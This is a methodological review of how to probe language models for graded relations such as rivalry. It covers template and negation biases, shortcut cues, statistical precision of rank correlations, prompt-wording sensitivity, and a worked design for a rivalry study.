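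A negated template can evidently have its own bias. Yoon and colleagues found that models tend to favour one answer to negated questions, and that they repeat their original answer more often when it is the favoured one. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 34% of these cases and in 53% of the others. That difference is hard to explain by supposing that models treat the "not" in these odd questions as a typing error.

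The models do register the negation internally, according to *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The study compared prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ____" with the same prompts without "not". Six open-weight models preferred the right one of two answers in 92% to 97% of cases without "not", but in only 45% to 58% with it. Adding "not" still shifted the odds towards the right answer for the negated prompt in at least 95% of cases, though often by too little to change which answer was more probable.

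Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to late attention modules, which pass information between tokens and here promoted associated words such as "frog". When they stopped these modules from using the earlier words, Mistral's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 65.9%, though this is the best result across layers, so the gain may be slightly overstated. Comparing one pair's scores under two wordings can therefore reveal information that a single score does not show, and one of the controls below is based on this comparison.

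### Natural sentences instead of templates

Hiding the answer in a natural sentence instead of a template might avoid the templates' strong biases. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) tested both approaches with 16 masked models on four datasets made from templates and six made from natural sentences. Google-RE and T-REx (LAMA's Wikidata facts) have both versions of the same facts. For example, one template produces "Tasos Neroutsos (born ____)", and the matching Wikipedia sentence is "Neroutsos was born in Athens in ____ to a wealthy family".

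On T-REx, BERT-large's accuracy fell from 0.72 with natural sentences to 0.30 with templates. These figures come from the paper's text, but its results table lists 0.56 for natural sentences, which would make the drop 26 points instead of 42. Averaged over all 16 models, accuracy fell from 0.21 to 0.11.

The models' ranking changed too, although BERT-large came first with both methods. RoBERTa-large fell from seventh to twelfth on T-REx when templates replaced the sentences, and RoBERTa-base rose from twelfth to seventh on Google-RE. Models also repeated the same answers more often with templates. Bio ClinicalBERT, which had further training on hospital notes, gave its most frequent answer about 40% more often.

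Shaier and colleagues report that higher accuracy went with lower perplexity on natural sentences but with higher perplexity on templates. To explain the template result, they suggest that less certain models are less likely to repeat the same answer. The correlations, 0.83 for templates and −0.60 for natural sentences, are not statistically significant (p = 0.16 and 0.20). The figure's caption omits the minus sign from −0.60.

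A more basic problem with this explanation is that each point in the two correlations appears to be a dataset, not a model. The published averages for the four template datasets and the six natural ones reproduce both correlations almost exactly. If each point is a dataset, the template result means only that the biomedical templates had both low perplexity and very low accuracy. The relationship can look quite different among models tested on the same data. On the T-REx templates, the three models with the lowest perplexity (DistilBERT and the two BERT models) were also the three most accurate.

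Shaier and colleagues conclude that natural sentences measure a model's knowledge better because they give a higher lower bound on it. They acknowledge that such sentences may contain irrelevant extra information, but relevant extra information would be a more serious problem. For example, a birth in Athens to a wealthy family is a clue to who Neroutsos was. BERT may also have seen the exact sentence, since it was trained on Wikipedia.

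Cao and colleagues showed how much such clues can matter by putting a retrieved passage before each statement. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.1% when the passage contained the answer and fell slightly, from 25.4% to 23.3%, when it didn't. Masking the answer in the passage removed only part of the benefit, mainly because BERT could often predict the masked word from the rest of the passage. Natural sentences can give away answers in the same way, so the higher scores they produce are not necessarily a better estimate of stored knowledge.

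For graded relations, natural sentences have another disadvantage. An article about the rivalry between Dell and HP would use different words from one about the UK and France, so the difference in scores would reflect the wording as well as the rivalries. A shared template at least applies the same bias to every pair.

### Closeness, fame and position

A bias can change a ranking only if it raises some pairs' scores more than others, which can happen when the bias depends on the names. Two entities that people often mention together can get a high score for any relation, as may have happened with Darth Vader and Obi-Wan Kenobi. A yes-or-no question can also make a model more likely to answer "yes" for famous names, or for any two names that seem to belong together.

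*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* measures several such effects on questions with a correct answer, such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The researchers tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten quantities, including river lengths, city populations and the hotness of peppers. Comparing the figures a model gave for the two entities would have produced the right answer much more often than its direct choices did. The smallest models' direct choices were barely better than chance.

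To find out what influenced the choices, the researchers had to separate fame from size. The more popular of two cities was also the larger one 63% of the time, so a model that always chose the famous city would seem to know something about populations. (For chemical elements, the more popular one had the higher atomic number only 24% of the time.) They therefore selected a balanced set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. For each cue, they divided the accuracy when it pointed to the right answer by the accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one:

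- The order of the two names was the strongest shortcut in every model. For Qwen3-1.7B the ratio was almost 2, meaning that the model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the correct name was in its preferred position.
- Popularity had a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.25.
- Association with words such as "longest" had a ratio of about 1.05 to 1.15.
- Whether the model's own numbers gave the right answer mattered more in larger models, where the ratio reached about 1.5.

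For the smallest models, a simple formula based on the three shortcuts predicted their choices better than the models' own numbers did. Letting Qwen3 models reason in writing before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points and, in the two larger ones, made the effect of all three shortcuts negligible.

The researchers used six wordings for each quantity, three asking for the larger entity and three for the smaller. Accuracy tended to be lower when the question asked for the smaller one, although in principle both questions require the same knowledge. The gap shrank as models got larger and almost disappeared in Qwen3-32B. Paraphrases of the same question usually produced the same choice, especially in larger models. A researcher who tests only paraphrases could therefore miss a bias that appears when the question is reversed.

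These results apply only partly to rivalry. A model answering "Are Dell and HP rivals?" doesn't have to choose one of the names, so their order may matter less. Order could matter a great deal if the model has to choose the clearer of two rivalries. The study's measure of association covers one entity and a set of adjectives, so it doesn't show how strongly a model favours two names that often occur together.

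### Four controls for rivalry and alliance

A researcher can look for these biases with four inexpensive changes to the prompt or the score. In each case, the question is how much the scores or the ranking change:

| Control | Example | If little changes | If much changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the entities | Replace Dell, HP or both with "N/A" | The template and any remaining name largely determine the score | The missing names matter, perhaps only through their type or fame |
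| Reverse the pair | Are HP and Dell competitors or rivals? | Good for rivalry; for influence, the model is ignoring direction | Position distorts the rivalry score; for influence, direction may be registering |
| Swap the description | Are Dell and HP friends or allies? | The score reflects general closeness | The model responds to the relation |
| Subtract the "No" score | log P(Yes) − log P(No) | The choice between "Yes" and the log-odds is unimportant | Some pairs lose more probability to "No" or to other replies |

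Removing both names from a yes-or-no question gives one score for the whole template, which can reveal a strong bias but gives no information about the order of the pairs. To study the ranking, the researcher has to remove one name at a time. If questions like "Are Dell and N/A competitors or rivals?" produce nearly the same ranking as the full questions, the scores depend mostly on single names. Xu and colleagues list several possible placeholders, including "N/A" and no text at all. Trying more than one is sensible because a placeholder can have its own bias.

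Swapping the description is probably the most informative control, because it keeps both names and changes only the relation. All the numbers in this example are invented, including people's ranking of the pairs from the clearest rivals (1) to the least clear (5). The scores are log-odds of "Yes".

| Pair | People's rivalry rank | Rivalry question | Alliance question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
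| Dell and HP | 1 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Wickes and Screwfix | 2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| The UK and France | 3 | 2.2 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| The CIA and MI6 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Netflix and Cadbury | 5 | −2.0 | −2.4 | 0.4 |

The rivalry question has a Spearman correlation of 0.7 with people's ranking of rivalry. The alliance question's correlation with the same ranking is only 0.2, so the model does respond to how the question describes the relation. Both figures depend on Netflix and Cadbury, a pair with no obvious connection that comes last with either question. Without that pair, the correlation falls to 0.4 for the rivalry question and −0.6 for the alliance question. Much of the 0.7 therefore came from recognising that one pair was unrelated.

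The swap is safer as a check than as a correction. Using the difference between the two scores to measure rivalry moves Wickes and Screwfix up from fourth place to second, where people put them. But it also puts Netflix and Cadbury above the UK and France, because an unrelated pair has low scores on both questions and the UK and France have high scores on both. Two countries can be rivals and allies at once, and subtraction lowers their rivalry score when they are. The correlation is again 0.7, with different errors.

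Subtracting the "No" score helps with replies that begin with neither word, but it doesn't remove a tendency to say "Yes" about famous or closely associated names, because that tendency raises "Yes" and lowers "No". The description swap is more likely to reveal this tendency, since pairs of such names would also have high alliance scores.

A model that answers "Yes" to both "Are Dell and HP rivals?" and "Are Dell and HP not rivals?" may be leaning towards "Yes", or, given the results on negation, it may be giving too little weight to the "not". Asking the negated question doesn't separate these two explanations, though it might look like a simpler way to detect the leaning.

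## How many entity pairs and how many templates does a sound comparison need?

In the invented table of rival pairs, removing Netflix and Cadbury lowered the rivalry question's correlation from 0.7 to 0.4. A single pair matters much less in RelEntLess, which has at least 84 test pairs per relation, but a different set of 84 pairs would still have given somewhat different scores. Rewording the question would also have changed the scores, and adding more pairs does not reduce this separate source of error.

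### How precise is a correlation from 88 pairs?

A correlation can't exceed 1, so near the top of the scale its margin of error is lopsided. Statisticians get around this by converting ρ to Fisher's scale, z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), on which errors are roughly symmetrical. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed this standard error for a Spearman correlation on that scale, where n is the number of pairs:

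SE(z) = √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)).

The alliance test has 88 pairs. If a model gets a correlation of 0.5 on it, z is 0.549, with a standard error of 0.115. The 95% interval for z is 0.549 ± 1.96 standard errors, or 0.324 to 0.775, which converts back to correlations of about 0.31 to 0.65.

Bonett and Wright checked the formula on 20,000 random samples for each combination of correlation and sample size. For correlations up to 0.9, about 95% of the intervals contained the true value, as they should. An older formula that ignores the size of the correlation gave intervals that were too narrow for strong correlations. They also calculated how many pairs a study needs for a 95% interval of a given total width:

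| Expected correlation | Width 0.3 | Width 0.2 | Width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 132 | 295 | 1,173 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 246 | 975 |
| 0.6 | 86 | 189 | 746 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 129 | 503 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many pairs. R Documentation's *size.ci.spear* describes a function that calculates the number of pairs for other values. The page recommends planning with the lowest plausible correlation, since low correlations need the most pairs.

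The formula assumes that pairs are independent and that scores have no ties, but RelEntLess meets neither assumption. The average of seven whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 can take only 29 values, so some of the 84 rival pairs must tie. The pairs are not fully independent because some entities recur. For example, Coca-Cola and Pepsi appear in both orders under the influence relation. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider than those the formula gives.

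### Which gaps in RelEntLess are larger than the error?

Ushio and colleagues report no intervals, but their scores allow a rough calculation. Multiplying SE(z) by 1 − ρ² converts it into correlation units. If two scores came from separate sets of pairs, with standard errors s₁ and s₂, the standard error of their difference would be √(s₁² + s₂²). The table applies this to Flan-T5 XXL, using the published version's scores (times 100):

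| Relation | List | Question | Gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival of | 61 | 74 | +13 | ±19 |
| Ally of | 32 | 56 | +24 | ±25 |
| Influenced by | 47 | 44 | −3 | ±25 |
| Known for | 44 | 70 | +26 | ±20 |
| Similar to | 40 | 66 | +26 | ±23 |
| Average | 44.8 | 62.0 | +17.2 | ±10 |

By this cautious standard, only "known for" and "similar to" show a clear gap on their own. The average gap of 17 points is well outside its margin of error because the errors of the five relations partly cancel. The reversal between models also exceeds the margin of error, which is about 10 points for each format. OPT 13B leads by 13.8 points with lists and trails by 12.2 with questions.

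These margins cover only the choice of pairs within the five relations. It is less certain whether questions would help Flan-T5 XXL with other graded relations, since its gaps range from −3 to +26 points. If we treat the five as a random sample of relations, the interval for the average gap is about 2 to 33 points.

Ushio and colleagues also note that Flan-UL2 scored higher than the human figure on rivalry, 79 to 75.9. The interval for the model's score runs from about 68 to 87, so the result is no evidence that it did better than a typical annotator.

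### Two templates, one set of pairs

In reality both templates rank the same pairs. If the 84 rival pairs happen to be easy ones, both scores go up and the gap between them changes little. The margins in the table ignore this, so they are usually too wide. The correct standard error of the difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2k·s₁s₂),

where k is the correlation between the two scores' errors. It depends on r₁ and r₂, the templates' correlations with people's ranking, and on c, their correlation with each other. For Pearson correlations in large samples,

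k = [c(1 − r₁² − r₂²) − ½r₁r₂(1 − r₁² − r₂² − c²)] / [(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)].

As an approximation, the same formula gives these intervals for Flan-T5 XXL's 13-point gap on rivalry:

| Correlation between the two templates' rankings | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 to 29 |
| 0.7 | 0 to 26 |
| 0.9 | 5 to 21 |

The same two scores can therefore be weak or strong evidence of a difference, depending on k, which Ushio and colleagues don't report. For OPT 13B, the average drop of 8.8 points from lists to questions is within the unpaired margin of 10. But both of its scores mostly measure how predictable the names are, so its two rankings probably agree closely. If k were 0.5, the margin would shrink to 7 and the drop would exceed it.

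With the scores for individual pairs, a researcher doesn't need the formula and can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 84 pairs at random from the 84, allowing the same pair to come up more than once.
2. Calculate both templates' correlations with people's ranking on this draw and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Each draw uses the same pairs for both templates, so the comparison accounts for agreement between the templates. If entities recur across pairs, it is safer to draw whole groups of pairs that share an entity.

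Accuracy comparisons also need a paired test. Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, asked 18 models about 1,272 facts in both directions, once for the object and once for the subject. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the facts that a model got right in one direction and wrong in the other. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in one format and 52 in another. If the results differ on ten questions and the model gets nine of those right in the first format, the p-value is 0.02. With the same totals, if the results differ on 40 questions and the model gets 24 of those right in the first format, the p-value is 0.27.

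### One wording per format

RelEntLess has one question wording and one list wording per relation. When the question does better, the reason could be the question format or a detail of that particular sentence, such as the square brackets or the words "as well", and the data can't separate the two. Averaging over the five relations doesn't help much, because they all use the same two templates and only the description changes.

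Chetvergov and colleagues show how large the effect of wording can be. They gave each model the same 16,637 multiple-choice questions based on Wikidata, with the same options in the same order, under seven neutral versions of the instructions. With so many questions, the choice of questions adds less than one point of error to a score.

Replacing the basic instructions with a version that asked for a concise answer lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 36.9% to 10.4% and raised Granite 3.3 8B's from 22.7% to 37.5%, which reversed their ranking. These are the most extreme changes among the 18 models, but they show that a template that works well for one model can be a poor choice for another.

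Part of the change may have little to do with stored facts. Every question offered "I don't know" as an option, and Qwen2.5-7B chose it so often that its accuracy was 6.6%, below the 8.6% expected from guessing. An instruction that makes a model choose this option more often lowers its accuracy, even if the model's stored facts are the same.

Rewording a question changes a rank correlation only if it affects some pairs more than others, but such uneven effects seem common. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models and found that the interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples. The share was above 70% on two tasks, judging whether one text follows from another and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A single wording was rarely the best or worst for every example. No one has measured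 the interaction's share for graded relations, but if it is similar, rewording a question would often reorder the pairs.

### Does the scoring cause the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact*, argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. When they scored Gemma 2 9B on the science questions of ARC-Challenge by comparing the log-likelihoods of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When they instead had another language model judge whether its written answers matched the correct ones, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

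The rankings of the models became more stable too. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two templates, for the same four open-weight models:

| Test | Log-likelihood | Judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A judge isn't always necessary. On mathematics problems, where the automatic scoring recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

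This is good evidence that careless scoring can make a model look erratic. An accuracy of 25% on questions with four options is no better than guessing, so with some templates the log-likelihoods apparently contained no useful information. But rankings of four models are coarse, since swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. The paper also reports that Gemma's judged accuracy varied by 0.17 across templates, which is impossible with 12 templates and a standard deviation of 0.005, though a range of 0.017 would fit.

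Some sensitivity to the template also remains after better scoring. When people checked a sample of answers, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Unrecognised answers can't explain the PROOF results either, because at most 145 of a model's 16,637 basic replies were invalid. But most of those models could write only one token, so PROOF doesn't show whether full written answers would be more stable.

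For rivalry, a judge can't simply replace probabilities, because written yes-or-no answers don't rank the pairs.

### Averaging, choosing or avoiding templates

The most direct remedy is to average the results over many templates. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts*, did this with BELIEF, a set of tests covering 41 Wikidata relations. They wrote five templates per relation, including statements and questions. GPT-4 paraphrased each one 19 times, and people removed the poor ones. They then calculated each model's accuracy 50,000 times with randomly chosen templates.

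When scores are averaged this way, a version of BERT that learned by predicting whole hidden words beats BERT-large, 13.6% to 11.0%. With a single template per relation, BERT-large had led by 24.54% to 24.48% (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024, *What Matters in Learning Facts in Language Models*, first version). Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the single template was misleading. But that lead was only about 15 facts out of more than 24,000, so the two models were nearly tied with one template. The averages are much lower than the single-template scores because they include wordings that work badly, so they show how a model does with a typical wording and not the most it can produce.

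The spread is as useful as the average. For Llama 3 8B without examples, average accuracy was 34.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points and a range of 28.6 points. The standard deviation is the better figure to publish, because the range is widened by a few very unusual combinations of templates among the 50,000 draws. The standard deviation would be larger for a single relation, since the errors of the 41 relations partly cancel in the average. If those errors are independent and each draw used one template per relation, it would be about √41 times as large, or more than 20 points. The paper describes drawing a prompt for each fact separately, but that would give an overall standard deviation of at most 0.3 points. Adding four examples worded with the same template as the tested fact reduced the overall standard deviation to 0.3 points.

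Averaging templates also dilutes their bias. For the BERT version trained on whole words, a measure of how strongly a template favours certain answers when the subject is meaningless fell from 0.304 for single templates to 0.217 for their average. Some drop was inevitable because the measure is based on entropy, and averaging several distributions gives a result at least as even as they are on average. But if all the templates favour famous pairs, their average will too.

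Choosing the best template on held-out pairs gives a higher score than averaging, but it takes more data than RelEntLess provides. With its 20 validation pairs, a correlation of 0.5 has a confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.78. If ten templates all had a true correlation of 0.5 and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.74 on average. This inflation is smaller when templates agree, and testing the winner on new pairs removes it from the published score, but the choice would still be close to random. The researcher would also have to repeat the selection for every model, because Voronov and colleagues, cited by Hua and colleagues, found no prompt format that was consistently best across models.

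Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, use prompts that contain only examples, with no wording to state the relation. Given "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", the model has to infer that the next item is a year of birth. On 12 relations and four models, choosing among 100 possible answers, this method got 78% right on average, compared with 71% for handwritten prompts and 50% for prompts mined from text. Much of the gain may come from the 50 examples rather than from leaving out the wording. For one relation, the researchers also put worded templates between the same examples, and the version without wording did about equally well or, for some models, better.

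The method doesn't suit rivalry well. It needs about 50 examples, and RelEntLess has five. Made-up people among the examples did little harm, but wrong birth years greatly reduced the model's confidence in the correct ones nearby. With a graded relation like rivalry, it isn't always clear which examples are wrong. Without the word "rival", the examples may also fail to identify the relation. Coca-Cola and Pepsi, one of the benchmark's examples for "similar to", would fit a list of rivals just as well.

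Pairwise comparisons keep the wording but test the ranking more directly. Kumar and colleagues tried them with a Llama 3 8B model that they had trained on other rankings. Averaged over six aspects of taste, such as sweetness and saltiness, the model's scores for individual foods correlated at 0.47 with people's ratings. Rankings built from comparisons reached 0.56 with five comparisons per food and 0.61 with 30. But the approach depends on a capable model. With three examples in the prompt and no such training, the same model was right in only 48% to 53% of the taste comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. The study also worded the comparisons ("Does banana taste sweeter than chicken?") differently from the individual scores ("Is … among the sweetest …?"), so it too mixes the effect of the format with that of the wording.

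At the opposite extreme, the researcher can leave the choice of facts to the model. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked 20 models to list every fact they could about an entity, then checked how many of the statements were supported and how much of a reference collection they covered. This avoids testing only the facts that a benchmark's designers thought of, but the prompt still affects the results. Llama 4 Scout had a combined score of 0.114 when asked for all facts at once and 0.198 when asked first for the relevant relations and then for the facts. Asking models to follow a fixed vocabulary made their statements more accurate but less complete.

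A free list also provides little information about how strong a relation is. If a model omits Disney Plus from its facts about Netflix, it may have run out of space or prioritized other facts. Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 entities in any other category. A ranking of rivals based on such lists would put politicians and athletes at a disadvantage. Free listing is more useful for finding pairs to test than for ranking them.

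Averaging over templates seems the best basis for a study of rivalry because it lets the researcher measure the error from wording. Pairwise comparisons are worth adding for strong models. If each of 84 entity pairs appears in 30 comparisons, the study needs 1,260 questions, or 2,520 if each comparison is asked in both orders.

### A worked design for a rivalry study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether yes-or-no questions match people's ranking of rivals better than statements do. The margin of error depends on the number of entity pairs and the number of wordings per format. This table bases the error from the choice of pairs on Flan-T5 XXL's two rivalry scores, with a correlation of 0.7 between the templates. It uses an invented standard deviation of 10 points between wordings of the same format.

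| Entity pairs | 1 wording per format | 3 wordings | 10 wordings | 20 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | ±31 | ±21 | ±16 | ±15 |
| 300 | ±29 | ±17 | ±11 | ±9 |
| 1,000 | ±28 | ±16 | ±10 | ±7 |

A study with 84 pairs and three wordings per format is more precise than one with 1,000 pairs and a single wording. After about ten wordings, adding pairs helps more than adding wordings, at least when the set of pairs is small. A pilot study should replace the invented 10 points with a measured value, and it needs more than one wording per format to do so.

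Three hundred pairs and ten wordings per format is a reasonable compromise. Even if a template's correlation with people's ranking is only 0.4, 300 pairs give a confidence interval about 0.2 wide. The pairs should be new, since models may have seen the ones in RelEntLess, and each entity should appear only once if possible. Most of the non-rival pairs should be related in some other way, because too many unrelated pairs, such as Netflix and Cadbury, would raise every template's score and hide the differences between templates.

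Seven people then rate every pair. Each RelEntLess annotator took almost ten hours to rate about 580 pairs, so this would take each person about five hours. More than seven raters would be better, because people disagree about rivalry. The correlation between one RelEntLess annotator's rivalry ratings and the average of the other six ranged from 0.54 to 0.86.

The researcher writes the templates as ten matched pairs, such as "Dell and HP compete with each other" and "Do Dell and HP compete with each other?" Any unusual word choice then affects both formats, which should reduce the margin below the ±11 in the table. People who don't know the results should check that all the templates mean the same thing and remove any that don't, such as "Dell and HP are enemies."

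The scores for statements and questions should both exclude the names. For statements, the researcher scores only the words after the names, such as "compete with each other". For questions, the score is the log-odds of "Yes" over "No", after adding together the probabilities of each answer's common spellings. Testing both orders of the names makes 12,000 prompts per model (300 pairs, 20 wordings and two orders). Repeating every prompt with alliance in place of rivalry, to control for general closeness, doubles that number. The first round uses no examples. A second round can add the same five example pairs to the prompts in both formats.

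Testing at least three model families, each with a base and an instruction-tuned version, would show whether tuning changes which format does better. For each model, the researcher calculates 20 correlations with people's ranking, averages the ten for each format, and subtracts one average from the other. The bootstrap now draws both entity pairs and couples of wordings. With only ten couples, its interval will be slightly too narrow. To compare two models, the researcher uses the same draws for both.

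Averaging the ten rankings first and then calculating one correlation measures how good the combined ranking is instead. That correlation is usually higher, as in the five-pair example with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.97. A paper should state which of the two measures it reports and use the same one for every model.

The published results should include:

- the full text of every prompt, the scored span, and the treatment of name order and spelling;
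- the correlation for every wording, with its interval, including the wordings that did badly;
- the difference between formats, with an interval that covers both pairs and wordings;
- the standard deviation between wordings and the correlation between the two formats' rankings;
- the results with the alliance wordings;
- each person's ratings and each model's score for every pair and wording.

The last item takes the least work and is probably the most valuable, because other researchers can use it to repeat the paired tests, try a different score or add their own wording.
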